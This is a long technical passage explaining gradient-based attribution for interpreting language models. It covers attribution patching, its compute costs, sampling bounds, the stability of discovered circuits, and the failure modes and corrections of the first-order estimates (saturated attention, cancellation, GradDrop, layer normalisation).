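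Checkpointing reduces memory use by storing only some of the activations and recomputing the rest. Suppose a network has 100 layers of equal size. The computer could store the activations of every tenth layer, then recompute the layers in between, ten at a time, as the backward pass reaches them. It would hold about 20 layers' activations at once instead of 100, but would have to do roughly one more forward pass of computation.

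### One metric or one cause

One gradient call gives the effects of all components on one metric. Finding their effects on each of the roughly 50,000 logits in GPT-2's output would take about 50,000 backward passes, although these could all share a forward pass. A weighted combination of outputs still counts as one metric. For the difference between two logits, for example, the backward pass starts with a sensitivity of 1 for the first logit and −1 for the second.

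Griewank gives an example of why no method can avoid this work in general. His function computes the sine of a weighted sum of n inputs, then multiplies it by m different constants to produce m outputs. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, evaluating the function takes about 2,000 multiplications. But it has a million slopes, one for each pair of input and output, and they are usually all different. Just writing them down takes far more work than evaluating the function.

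Forward-mode differentiation suits the opposite case, with one cause and many outputs. It starts at a chosen component and computes how fast each later quantity changes as that component changes. In the toy network, we start with a rate of 1 for a. Then b also changes at a rate of 1, and y changes at a rate of 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5. Each pass takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary run, according to *Second-Order Forward-Mode Automatic Differentiation for Optimization* (2024), and doesn't need to store values for a backward pass. One pass could show how a small change to one attention head affects all 50,000 logits, but finding the effects of all 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL would take 1,200 passes, even for a single metric.

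### From a slope to an effect

A slope is measured in units of the metric per unit of the component. A slope of 10 could belong to an important neuron, or to one whose activation never changes by more than 0.001. To turn a slope into an effect, we multiply it by the size of a change in the component, and the right size depends on the question.

To estimate the effect of replacing a component's value with its value from another prompt, we multiply the component's gradient by the patch difference, which is the new value minus the present one. To estimate the effect of removing the component by setting it to zero, we multiply the gradient by minus the present value. To compare how much components typically move the metric, we can multiply each component's gradient by its natural spread, such as its standard deviation over many prompts.

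These choices can rank components differently. Suppose neuron A has a slope of 0.5, an activation of 4 (3.8 on the contrasting prompt), and a standard deviation of 1. Neuron B has a slope of 2, an activation of 0.2 (0.7 on the contrasting prompt), and a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Size of the change | Estimated effect for A | Estimated effect for B |
|---|---|---|
| One unit (the slope alone) | 0.5 | 2 |
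| Patch difference | −0.1 | 1 |
| Removal | −2 | −0.4 |
| One standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.4 |

B matters more for the difference between these two prompts, but removing A would change the metric more. These results are consistent because each row of the table measures a different effect.

The slope alone is also a poor basis for comparison because it depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a network with ReLU neurons, we can multiply all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (the constant added to its input) by 10 and divide all its outgoing weights by 10. The neuron's output becomes 10 times larger, but the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase, so the network computes the same function. A slope of 2 becomes 0.2 and a patch difference of 0.5 becomes 5, so their product is still 1. Any positive scaling factor cancels in the same way, including when we multiply the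 slope by the change from removal or by the standard deviation. Rankings by any of these three products therefore don't depend on the scale.

A weight has the same value on every prompt, so it has no patch difference and no spread across prompts. The natural size for the change is the weight's own value, which gives an estimate of the effect of deleting the weight.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses the patch difference as the size. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda introduced it under that name, in a project that he began at the AI company Anthropic and for which he gives much of the credit to his colleagues there. Kramár and colleagues also point to two earlier papers, from 2016 and 2017, that suggested the same kind of first-order estimate. For a component with several activations, such as the output of an attention head, the formula is

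estimated effect = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … = g · δ,

where δ lists the patch differences and g lists the slopes at the original values.

The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The first forward pass runs the contrasting prompt and stores its activations. The second runs the original prompt, and the backward pass computes the gradient for that run. The remaining work for each component is one subtraction and one multiplication per activation, plus some addition.

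In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head separately at each position in a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, counting the backward pass as two, so it is about 30,000 times faster. Its estimates can be wrong when the patch makes a large change, so Nanda presents it as a way to find promising components that researchers can then check with actual patching.

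In the toy network, let the original input be x = 1.5 and the contrasting input be x = 2, so that the patch difference is 1 for both a and b. The estimated effects therefore equal the slopes, which are 5 for a and 3 for b. The true effects, found earlier, are 6 and 3. Patching in the other direction requires the gradient from the other run. At a = 4 the slope is 7, so the estimated effect of changing a back to 3 is −7, while the true effect is −6.

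The two estimates for the original run add up to 8, although y differs by only 6 between the inputs. This is mainly because the estimate for a includes its effect through b, so the sum counts that part twice. Nanda notes that estimates can be added for components in the same layer, such as the heads of one attention layer, but not for components in different layers. The sum within a layer is the estimated effect of patching all those components together.

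*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) showed that the same three passes can also estimate the effect of every connection between components. For each connection, we multiply the earlier component's patch difference by the slope of the metric with respect to the later component's input from the earlier one. In the toy network, the direct connection from a to the product gets 1 × 2 = 2, and the connection from a to b gets 1 × 3 = 3. These add up to the estimate of 5 for a.

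### Directions, learned features and weights

The components so far have been quantities that the network computes explicitly, but researchers are often more interested in directions, which mix many activations. Suppose a layer has three activations and the gradient there is g = (2, −1, 0.5). Moving the activations by a small amount t in the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) changes them by 0.6t, 0.8t and 0. The metric then changes by 2 × 0.6t − 1 × 0.8t = 0.4t, so the slope in this direction is 0.4. In general, the slope in any direction v is the dot product g · v, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

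Measuring learned features this way takes very little extra computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that each feature of a sparse autoencoder has a fixed direction in the layer. Raising a feature's activation by one unit adds its direction to the layer's activations, so the feature's slope is the dot product of that direction with the gradient. For a layer with 4,000 activations and 16,384 features, all the dot products take about 66 million multiplications per token, compared with roughly 9 billion for a forward pass through a model with 9 billion weights. Researchers can also save the gradient and use it later to measure features they had not found when they ran the model.

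The same arithmetic covers the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The patch difference of the whole layer equals the sum of each feature's change times its direction, plus the change in the reconstruction error. Taking the dot product of each term with the gradient splits the layer's estimated effect into one number per feature and one for the error. If the error's number is large, the features leave out much of what matters for the metric.

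The backward pass also returns the slopes for all the weights. A weight multiplies a stored activation to produce part of a later quantity, so its slope is that activation times the sensitivity of the later quantity. In the toy network, this gave 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 for w. Training requires only the slopes for weights, and training software usually discards the slopes for activations after using them. Anyone who wants to study activations has to tell the software to keep those slopes.

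The slopes for weights and activations describe different interventions. A language model uses the same weights at every position in a text, so changing one weight affects the computation at all of them, and its slope is a sum over positions. An activation belongs to one position in one prompt. If a gradient call processes several prompts together and the metric is summed over them, the call returns a separate slope for each activation on each prompt but only one total for each weight, and slopes of opposite sign can cancel in that total.

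## How does the cost grow with the number of parameters and the accuracy wanted?

The total compute needed to measure slopes is the compute per gradient call times the number of calls. The compute per call grows in proportion to the number of parameters (the model's weights and other trained numbers) and the number of tokens in the prompt. One call is enough for one prompt and one metric, however many components there are. A claim about how components behave in general requires an average over many prompts, and the number of calls then usually depends much more on the accuracy we want than on the number of components.

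### The work in one call

As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, because the model multiplies each weight by an activation and adds the result to a running sum. A backward pass takes about twice as many, so a gradient call, which runs both, takes about 6. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count.

The rules leave out the computation for comparing tokens in attention heads, which grows with the square of the prompt's length. In Chinchilla 70B, this adds at most 2% to the total for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, but it would at least double the total for a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

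Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla (80 layers × 32,768 neurons per layer × 1,024 tokens). The rules of thumb give the following costs.

| Task | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 2 × 70 billion × 1,024 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| One gradient call | 6 × 70 billion × 1,024 | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Patching each neuron activation separately | 2.7 billion forward passes | 3.9 × 10²³ |
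| Training Chinchilla | 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Patching every activation on this one prompt would take about two-thirds as much computation as training the model. Reusing the results from layers before each patch would halve the work on average, and reusing those from earlier tokens would halve it again, leaving about 10²³ operations. Attribution patching takes 5.7 × 10¹⁴ operations, including a forward pass on the contrasting prompt.

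The gap between patching and gradients widens as models and prompts grow. Doubling the prompt's length doubles the work in a gradient call but quadruples the work of patching every activation, because there are twice as many activations to patch and each run takes twice as long. Doubling the width of every layer multiplies the work by 4 for a gradient call and by 8 for patching. Changing each of Chinchilla's 70 billion weights in a separate run would take about 10²⁵ operations, or 17 times the computation used to train it, whereas the gradient call that gives the slopes for the activations can also give the slopes for all the weights.

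### How many prompts an average needs

Suppose we measure one component's slope on n prompts, drawn independently from the population we care about, and every slope lies between −B and B. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the average of the n slopes misses the true average by more than ε:

chance of a miss ≤ 2 · exp(−nε² / 2B²)

With N components, the chance that at least one average misses is at most N times as large. This step, the union bound, holds even if the components' slopes depend on one another, so the same n gradient calls can serve all of them. To keep the chance of any miss below p, we need

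2N · exp(−nε² / 2B²) ≤ p,

and solving for n gives

n ≥ (2B²/ε²) · ln(2N/p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows the result for B = 1 and p = 0.05.

| Components | Prompts for ε = 0.1 | Prompts for ε = 0.05 | Prompts for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 3,000 | 74,000 |
| 1 million | 3,500 | 14,000 | 350,000 |
| 1 billion | 4,900 | 20,000 | 490,000 |

Going from a million components to a billion adds only about 1,400 prompts at ε = 0.1, because N appears inside a logarithm. Halving ε quadruples the number of prompts.

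For Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron activations, the formula gives about 5,100 prompts, if the prompts share a format so that each position plays the same role in all of them. That many gradient calls take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/200,000 of the training computation. Patching every activation on each of those prompts would take more than 3,000 times the training computation.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, derive essentially the same formula for a related score. They wanted to find the learned features that make a language model refuse harmful requests, so that further training could leave those features unchanged. They score each feature by multiplying its activation by the slope of the log-probability of a refusal, then averaging over harmful prompts. Features whose average is at least γ form the "safety circuit". If scores lie in a range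 of width B, their proof requires (2B²/γ²) · ln(2N/p) prompts to bring every average within γ/2 of its true value.

The paper assumes that the activations are bounded, but the proof requires the scores to be bounded, and a bounded activation can still have a very large slope. The proof also doesn't support the theorem's bound on the number of features that the method wrongly includes or leaves out, which shrinks to zero as the number of prompts grows. If a feature's true average is exactly at the cut-off γ, the estimate will fall below γ about half the time, however many prompts we use. Accurate estimates of the averages therefore don't guarantee a correct list of features when many of the true averages are close to γ.

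Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which slopes jump between −B and B. Most slopes vary much less, so it often requires more samples than necessary. Asiaee compared a bound of this type with one that adapts to the variation in the data, testing whether restoring 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small recovers at least 90% of the model's preference for the right name in the name task. Confirming this took 1,875 prompts with the Hoeffding-type bound and 102 with the adaptive bound. Across Asiaee's experiments, the reduction was typically 10- to 30-fold. These experiments used finite interventions with scores between 0 and 1, but the same statistics apply to slopes with known limits.

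The basic formula also assumes that we choose n in advance. Researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing, which makes a false conclusion more likely. Asiaee's bounds remain valid when researchers do this, but they require somewhat more prompts than a fixed-n bound of the same type.

### When the formula is too hopeful

The formula needs a value for B, but slopes in a real network may have no useful limit. Suppose a component has a slope of 1,000 on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on all the others. Its true average slope is 0.1. A sample of 3,500 prompts has a 70% chance of containing none of the rare prompts, in which case the estimate is zero. If the sample does contain one, the estimate is at least 0.29. Setting B to 1,000 would make the formula valid but would raise the number of prompts needed a millionfold, to 3.5 billion.

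One remedy is to clip extreme values, which Asiaee suggests for metrics without natural limits, such as logit differences, but clipping changes the quantity we are estimating. If we clip the slopes in this example to between −1 and 1, their average falls from 0.1 to 0.0001. Asiaee argues that clipping is often acceptable because extreme results may come from interventions that push the network off-distribution. This argument doesn't apply to gradients at natural states, where a very large slope describes how the network behaves on an ordinary input.

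Small effects are a more common difficulty. An estimate with an error of 0.1 is good enough for a component with an average slope of 2 but useless for one with an average slope of 0.01. Measuring the smaller slope to within 10% requires ε = 0.001, which takes 10,000 times as many prompts as ε = 0.1, or 35 million prompts for a million components. When a behaviour depends on many components that each contribute a little, most of the average slopes may be this small.

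The number of prompts needed also changes if we measure error over the whole gradient vector. The length of the error vector is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, and its expected squared length is the total variance of all the slopes divided by the number of prompts. Suppose each slope is equally likely to be 1 or −1 on any prompt, so its variance is 1. With 3,500 prompts, the typical error in each average is only about 0.017, but the error vector for a million components has a length of about 17. Reducing that length to 0.1 would take 100 million prompts, and twice as many components would need twice as many prompts.

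The relevant measure is often the relative error, which is the error divided by the length of the true gradient. It need not grow with N. If every component's average slope is as large as its standard deviation, 100 prompts bring the relative error down to about 10% for any number of components, because the true gradient gets longer as fast as the error does. The relative error grows when most components add variation but no average effect. For example, if 100 components have an average slope of 1 and a million others average zero, all with a variance of 1, a relative error of 10% takes about a million prompts.

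To rank components, we need each slope to be accurate on its own, so the logarithmic formula applies. The error over the whole vector matters when we use all the slopes together, for example to predict the combined effect of changing every activation in a layer.

### Estimating slopes without gradients

When a researcher can run a model but can't compute its gradients, the simplest substitute is the finite difference from the previous section, which takes N + 1 runs. Another option is to nudge all the components at once in random directions.

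Suppose a metric has a slope of 3 for one component and −1 for another. If we raise both by the same small amount, the metric rises by 3 − 1 = 2 per unit. Multiplying this by the direction (1, 1) gives (2, 2) as an estimate of the slopes. If we instead raise the first and lower the second, the metric rises by 3 + 1 = 4 per unit, and multiplying by (1, −1) gives (4, −4). Both estimates are inaccurate, but their average is (3, −1), which matches the true slopes.

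This worked because the two directions are perpendicular. Independent random directions usually overlap, so the errors cancel more slowly. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, analysed the version in which each component's nudge follows a bell curve. If the nudges are tiny and the metric has no rounding error, their variance formula gives

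(average squared error) / (squared length of the gradient) = (N + 1)/K

for K random directions. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 runs per component, or 100 million runs for a million components. Nudging the components one at a time would take a million and give nearly exact slopes. Berahas and colleagues prove that the number of random directions must grow at least in proportion to N. They conclude that random directions have no advantage for the standard optimisation methods they studied.

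In general, measuring the full gradient for N parameters takes at least N measured changes, whichever directions are chosen. Each run returns one number, so with fewer changes there is at least one direction in which the gradient could have any slope. Fewer changes are enough only if the researcher knows something about the gradient in advance, for instance that nearly all the slopes are zero.

Rounding error limits the accuracy even with N runs. Berahas and colleagues bound the error in each slope by Lh/2 + 2r/h, where h is the step size, r is the largest error in the metric, and L limits the curvature. With L = 1 and r = 0.01, the bound is smallest at a step of 0.2, where each slope can be off by up to 0.2. With a million components, the error vector could have a length of 200.

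Kramár and colleagues estimate patching effects with a related method called subsampling. They patch a random set of components in each run, then compare the average effect of the sets that include a given component with the average effect of those that don't, so every run provides information about every component. Each run can also use a different prompt, so averaging over prompts doesn't multiply the number of runs the way it does when one patches each component on each prompt. But the other components in each set add noise, and the estimate is unbiased only if the effect of patching several components together equals the sum of their separate effects.

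### How much scores vary in practice

To use the sampling formulas, we need to know how much scores vary between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for the connections between components in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The three tasks were the name task, subject–verb agreement, and choosing a year later than the one in the prompt. They mainly wanted to test how stable circuits are, meaning the small sets of connections that researchers select to explain a behaviour.

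They first computed the exact effect of replacing each connection's value on each prompt. This takes two forward passes per connection per prompt, so they did it only in GPT-2 small. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the average effect. For first-order gradient estimates of the same effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Méloux and colleagues attribute the difference to noise from the approximation. The gradient is the same every time on a given prompt, but the gap between the estimate and the exact effect can differ from prompt to prompt. The gradient estimates also had smaller averages than the exact effects, which would raise the ratio even if the spread were the same.

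The relative standard error of an average over n prompts is the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, divided by √n. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 25 prompts when the ratio is 0.5 and 100 when it is 1. Gradient estimates still take far less compute than exact measurements, but using more prompts only brings the result closer to the average first-order estimate, which may differ from the average exact effect.

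Méloux and colleagues then tested how these variations affect the circuits. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement (the bootstrap), and searched for a circuit using each one. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one.

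| Source of new data | Average Jaccard index | Connections shared by two circuits of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 72 |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 88 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89 |

The circuits from the bootstrap also matched the full model least often. On average, they gave a different answer on 44% of prompts, compared with 30% for circuits from newly generated prompts and 15% for circuits from paraphrases.

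Méloux and colleagues take these results to mean that the choice of connections depends heavily on the sample, while the broader mechanism is more stable. Sampling error alone wouldn't produce such a large gap, because a fresh dataset should vary about as much as a bootstrap sample of the same size. The experiments on stability across datasets also used a path method, which sums gradients at several points, so they don't measure the stability of circuits found with single gradients.

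The choice of method also mattered. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven variants of the search found circuits for the year task with between 10 and 33 connections. The circuit least like the median circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.086 with it. On the name task, the circuits had only 3 to 12 connections, and their outputs differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. Much of the variation between circuits on that task may therefore be between poor explanations of the behaviour.

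Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This is demanding for small circuits, since two circuits with seven connections each that differ in just one have an index of 6/8, or 0.75.

A small error in a score can change which connections pass a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.10 and two connections have true averages of 0.11 and 0.09, an error of 0.02 in either can put it on the wrong side. To separate two averages reliably, the error in each must be less than half the difference between them, so connections that are half as far apart need four times as many prompts. Reporting the scores with their uncertainty avoids forcing a yes-or-no decision on connections near the cut-off.

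### The cost of interactions

The estimates so far cover only the slope of each component taken separately. Measuring how components interact takes much more compute. N components form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the curvature for each pair measures how much changing one component alters the slope of the other. A Hessian-vector product gives the curvature between one chosen direction and every component, and takes about one more backward pass than computing a gradient, so finding all the pairwise interactions takes about N of these products.

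The toy network's last step is y = a · b, with a = 3 and b = 2, so the slope of y is 2 with respect to a and 3 with respect to b. Raising a by one unit leaves the first slope at 2 and raises the second from 3 to 4. The Hessian-vector product for that direction is the change in the two slopes, (0, 1), and the 1 is the interaction between a and b.

Estimating all pairwise interactions is manageable for a few large components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. 144 Hessian-vector products, one along each head's patch difference, give second-order estimates for all the pairs on one prompt. For Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron activations, the same procedure would take about twice the computation used to train the model, even if each product took no more work than a gradient call. It would produce 3.6 × 10¹⁸ distinct pairwise estimates, which would fill about 7 million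 terabytes at two bytes each.

Pairs may not be enough either. If y = a · b · c and all three factors are zero, then every slope and every pairwise curvature is zero, but setting all three factors to 1 raises y by 1. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete causal account requires intervening on every subset of the N components, which takes 2ᴺ forward passes. That is about 67 million passes for the 26 heads that perform the name task in GPT-2 small, and about 2 × 10⁴³ for all 144 heads.

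Researchers usually want one small set of neurons that explains a behaviour, not the effect of every subset. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find one. One of their problems is to find at most k neurons such that the network gives its answer for input y when those neurons take their values from y and all the others take their values from input x. They prove that this problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. They also rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest set.

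The proofs concern multi-layer perceptrons, simple feedforward networks that also form part of every transformer layer. They describe the worst case, so a particular trained network could be easier to analyze, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. The results are consistent with gradients taking little compute, because a list of N slopes doesn't identify the smallest set of neurons that works together.

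A less ambitious version of the problem is easy. Adolfi and colleagues call a set quasi-minimal if it produces the answer and contains at least one neuron whose removal would stop it from doing so. To find one, we can put the neurons in any order and patch the first half. If this produces the answer for y, we try a smaller share of the list, and if not, a larger one. Patching no neurons fails and patching all of them succeeds, so repeatedly halving the interval leads to a neuron whose addition turns failure into success. For a million neurons this takes about 20 tests. The set may contain many neurons that aren't needed, but putting the neurons with the largest gradient estimates first may make the set smaller.

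## When does the gradient mispredict a larger change?

Attribution patching assumes that the slope stays the same from a component's original value to its replacement value, but in the toy network the slope with respect to a rises from 5 at a = 3 to 7 at a = 4. Taylor's theorem relates the error of the estimate to how the slope changes between the two values.

### The error formula

Suppose we move a component from a to a + δ in many tiny steps. The exact effect is the sum, over all the steps, of the step's length times the slope at that point. Attribution patching uses the starting slope, g, for every step. If the slope changes at a steady rate H, which is the curvature, it goes from g to g + Hδ, and its average is g + Hδ/2. Multiplying this average by the distance δ gives

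exact effect = gδ + ½Hδ² + remainder.

The first term is the attribution patching estimate, so the other two terms add up to its error. The remainder accounts for changes in the curvature and is zero if the curvature is constant. In the toy network the curvature is 2 everywhere, so for δ = 1 the formula gives 5 + 1 = 6, which is the exact effect.

For a component with several activations, H becomes a table of second derivatives (the Hessian) and the middle term becomes ½δᵀHδ. The product δᵀHδ is the curvature along the patch difference. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also bounds the remainder. If the curvature changes by at most L per unit of distance, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch difference. Nobody knows L exactly for a language model, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points along each patch. The bound held for 82%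 of patches in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, and failed for the rest because the estimate of L was too low.

The formula also explains why the error shrinks with the square of the change. When the patch is half as long, the slope changes about half as much along it, and that discrepancy applies over half the distance, so the error falls to about a quarter. In the toy network, halving δ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the error from 1 to 0.25, or from 20% of the estimate to 10%. This rule holds only while the patch is small enough for the remainder to be negligible. Researchers can't freely choose the size of a patch difference, because it depends on the two prompts.

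### Saturated attention

The remainder is often large in attention heads. At each position in the text, a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key from every position up to that one. Each comparison produces a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average information from those positions.

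If only one key changes, its weight w follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve given by w = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is that key's score relative to the combined scores of the other positions. The curve saturates, or becomes nearly flat, when s is far above or below zero.

The weight w is a sigmoid of s, so its slope is w(1 − w). Moving s from −6 to 2 raises w from 0.0025 to 0.881, an increase of 0.878. The slope at s = −6 is about 0.0025. Over a distance of 8, it predicts an increase of only 0.020 and misses 98% of the effect. The curvature at −6 is also tiny, so most of the error is in the remainder after the second-order term.

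| Starting score | New score | True change in weight | Change the slope predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2 | +0.878 | +0.020 |
| 2 | −6 | −0.878 | −0.840 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.762 | −0.420 |
| 2 | −12 | −0.881 | −1.470 |
| 6 | −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 |

The first two rows describe the same two states, but the estimate is almost useless from one and good from the other, so the error depends on which run is the starting point. If a head gives a name almost no weight on the original prompt and a lot of weight on the contrasting one, the gradient on the original prompt will make it look as if the name's key hardly matters.

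Swapping the two runs doesn't always help. The estimate in the second row is good partly by luck, since the same slope predicts about half the true change when the score moves to −2 and far too much when it moves to −12. In the last row both ends are saturated, so the estimate fails whichever run the gradient is taken from.

### Correcting for saturation

In March 2024, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied these failures, mainly false negatives, which are important components with small estimates. One exact patch is enough to expose a false positive, but finding a false negative may require patching every component, which the gradient was supposed to avoid. Nanda had made the same argument when he introduced the method.

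The researchers ranked the components of Pythia-12B by true effect and by estimated effect. Many of the false negatives were keys and queries whose replacement changed an attention weight substantially, as we would expect from saturation.

The fix computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Suppose the metric rises by 3 per unit of attention weight. For the move from −6 to 2, ordinary attribution patching gives 3 × 0.020 = 0.06, while the corrected estimate is 3 × 0.878 = 2.63. The fix doesn't account for later layers, which may still respond nonlinearly to the new weight.

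For a query, the fix combines the contrasting run's query with the original run's keys and applies softmax again. Reapplying softmax separately for every key would take computation that grows with the cube of the prompt's length. The shortcut is that changing one key changes the log-odds of its weight, ln(w/(1 − w)), by exactly the change in its score. In the example, the log-odds go from −6 to 2, so the new weight is 0.881, and all the other weights shrink by the same factor. With this shortcut, correcting every key and query takes less computation than two forward passes.

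### Effects that cancel

The study's other source of false negatives is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 10 directly but lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is 90% too low. Such opposing effects can arise from the compensation between layers that McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023.

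Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, which is equivalent to holding the output fixed. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates so that positive and negative estimates can't cancel.

Suppose the component in the example is in the first of six layers, and its whole indirect effect runs through layer 4. Dropping layer 4 leaves only the direct effect, 10. Dropping layer 2, 3, 5 or 6 leaves the estimate at 0.1, and dropping the component's own layer gives zero. GradDrop adds these estimates to get 10.4, then divides by 5 instead of 6 to make up for the zero from the component's own layer. The result, 2.08, is twice the true effect, but a researcher is much less likely to overlook the component with this estimate than with 0.1.

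GradDrop takes one extra backward pass per layer, or 36 for Pythia-12B. Reusing intermediate results roughly halves this cost.

To check whether cancellation was responsible, the researchers divided the direct effect by the total effect. This ratio is 10 in the example above, and its median was 0.77 among components with any direct effect. Of the three worst neuron false negatives that GradDrop corrected, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, which fits the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects.

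### Tests against other fast methods

The researchers combined the two corrections into a method called AtP\* and tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Some prompts asked which country a city is in, some came from the name task, and others required a choice between "a" and "an". They also used a pair of unrelated text passages. For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the most important components. The count included computing the estimates and then patching components one by one, starting with the largest estimate.

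Ordinary attribution patching outperformed all three alternatives, and the corrections improved it further. The alternatives were patching components in an uninformed order, using the subsampling method from the previous section, and patching whole blocks of components before searching inside the blocks with the largest effects. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, where the patches changed much more than one fact. When the researchers required each method to find only 90% of the top components, the results showed that the corrected method's remaining false negatives were a small minority.

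GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt. They recommend using both GradDrop and the attention fix for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many prompts, they recommend the attention fix alone for the parts of attention heads and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

AtP\* also did notably worse on the name task when the researchers reversed the direction of patching. In the main tests, they had started from the prompt that shows the behaviour and patched in values from the other prompt. They had no satisfactory explanation for the difference. Saturation in the patched head can't be the whole reason, because AtP\* already corrects for it, but the method still uses a linear approximation for all the attention heads in later layers.

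Even the corrected method can miss components, so the study includes a statistical check. It patches random sets of the components with low estimates, as in subsampling, and finds the smallest threshold θ such that, at a chosen confidence level, every one of these components has an effect below θ. For example, a researcher might conclude with 99% confidence that no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect above θ. Like subsampling, the check assumes that effects roughly add up, and it also assumes that the measurements roughly follow a bell curve.

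These tests support using attribution patching to search for important components in Pythia models. They provide little evidence about whether its estimates are accurate, because Kramár and colleagues compared rankings and did not report how close the estimates were to the true effects.

### Gradient shattering

A slope can also mislead when the function is far from flat. Consider f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1,000x). Its graph stays within 0.01 of a straight line with a slope of 1, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. At x = 0 the slope is 11, which predicts that f will rise by 11 between x = 0 and x = 1. The true rise is about 1.01. The slope gives accurate predictions only for steps much shorter than one ripple (about 0.006).

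In a deep network, the slope may change many times over a short distance, because each ReLU unit adds a kink where the slope jumps, and later layers can fold the function again at kinks of their own. In the extreme case, called gradient shattering, gradients at two nearby points have almost nothing in common. Transformers are partly protected because a signal can bypass each block. If a block computes x + h(x), its slope is 1 plus the slope of h, and the 1 stays the same however erratic h is.

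*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* gives gradient shattering as a reason to modify the gradient before using it, citing 2017 work by Balduzzi and colleagues. Estimates from the modified gradient can still have the wrong sign. In Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers used it to select the 16 neurons predicted to most increase the score of the correct French translation of an English word. When they changed a sample of these neurons one at a time, some lowered the score. This doesn't show that shattering was the cause, since ordinary curvature can have the same result.

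### Which components suffer most

Nanda found that attribution patching works decently for small components, such as attention head outputs, and badly for large ones, such as the residual stream. Every block adds its output to the residual stream, which is a running total at each position in the text. Patching it at one position replaces everything earlier layers have computed there, so the patch difference is usually large.

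Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block uses it, seemed a likely cause of these errors. A simplified version divides a vector by its length. Suppose the original vector is (1, 0) and the contrasting one is (0, 1). Patching replaces the original with the contrasting vector, which lowers the first coordinate of the normalised vector from 1 to 0. But the gradient predicts no change in that coordinate, because its slope at (1, 0) is zero in every direction. Stretching the vector has no effect after the division, and a tiny sideways move has almost none.

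Nanda suggested treating the length as a constant when computing the gradient, which gives the exact answer in this example. It can also make the prediction worse. Shrinking (1, 0) to (0.9, 0) has no effect after normalisation, but with a constant length we would predict a fall of 0.1. Kramár and colleagues analysed the geometry and found that treating the length as constant generally helps when the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, but often hurts when they are closer.

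Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether layer normalisation causes these errors in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They gradually replaced every layer normalisation in GPT-2 small with a fixed linear operation, retraining the model slightly as they went. They compared attribution patching with exact patching of the residual stream on 480 prompts from the name task. The errors were about the same as in a control model that kept its normalisation and had the same amount of extra training. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Retraining changes a model in other ways too, but this is good evidence that layer normalisation isn't the main source of error, at least for this model and task. They conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the network.

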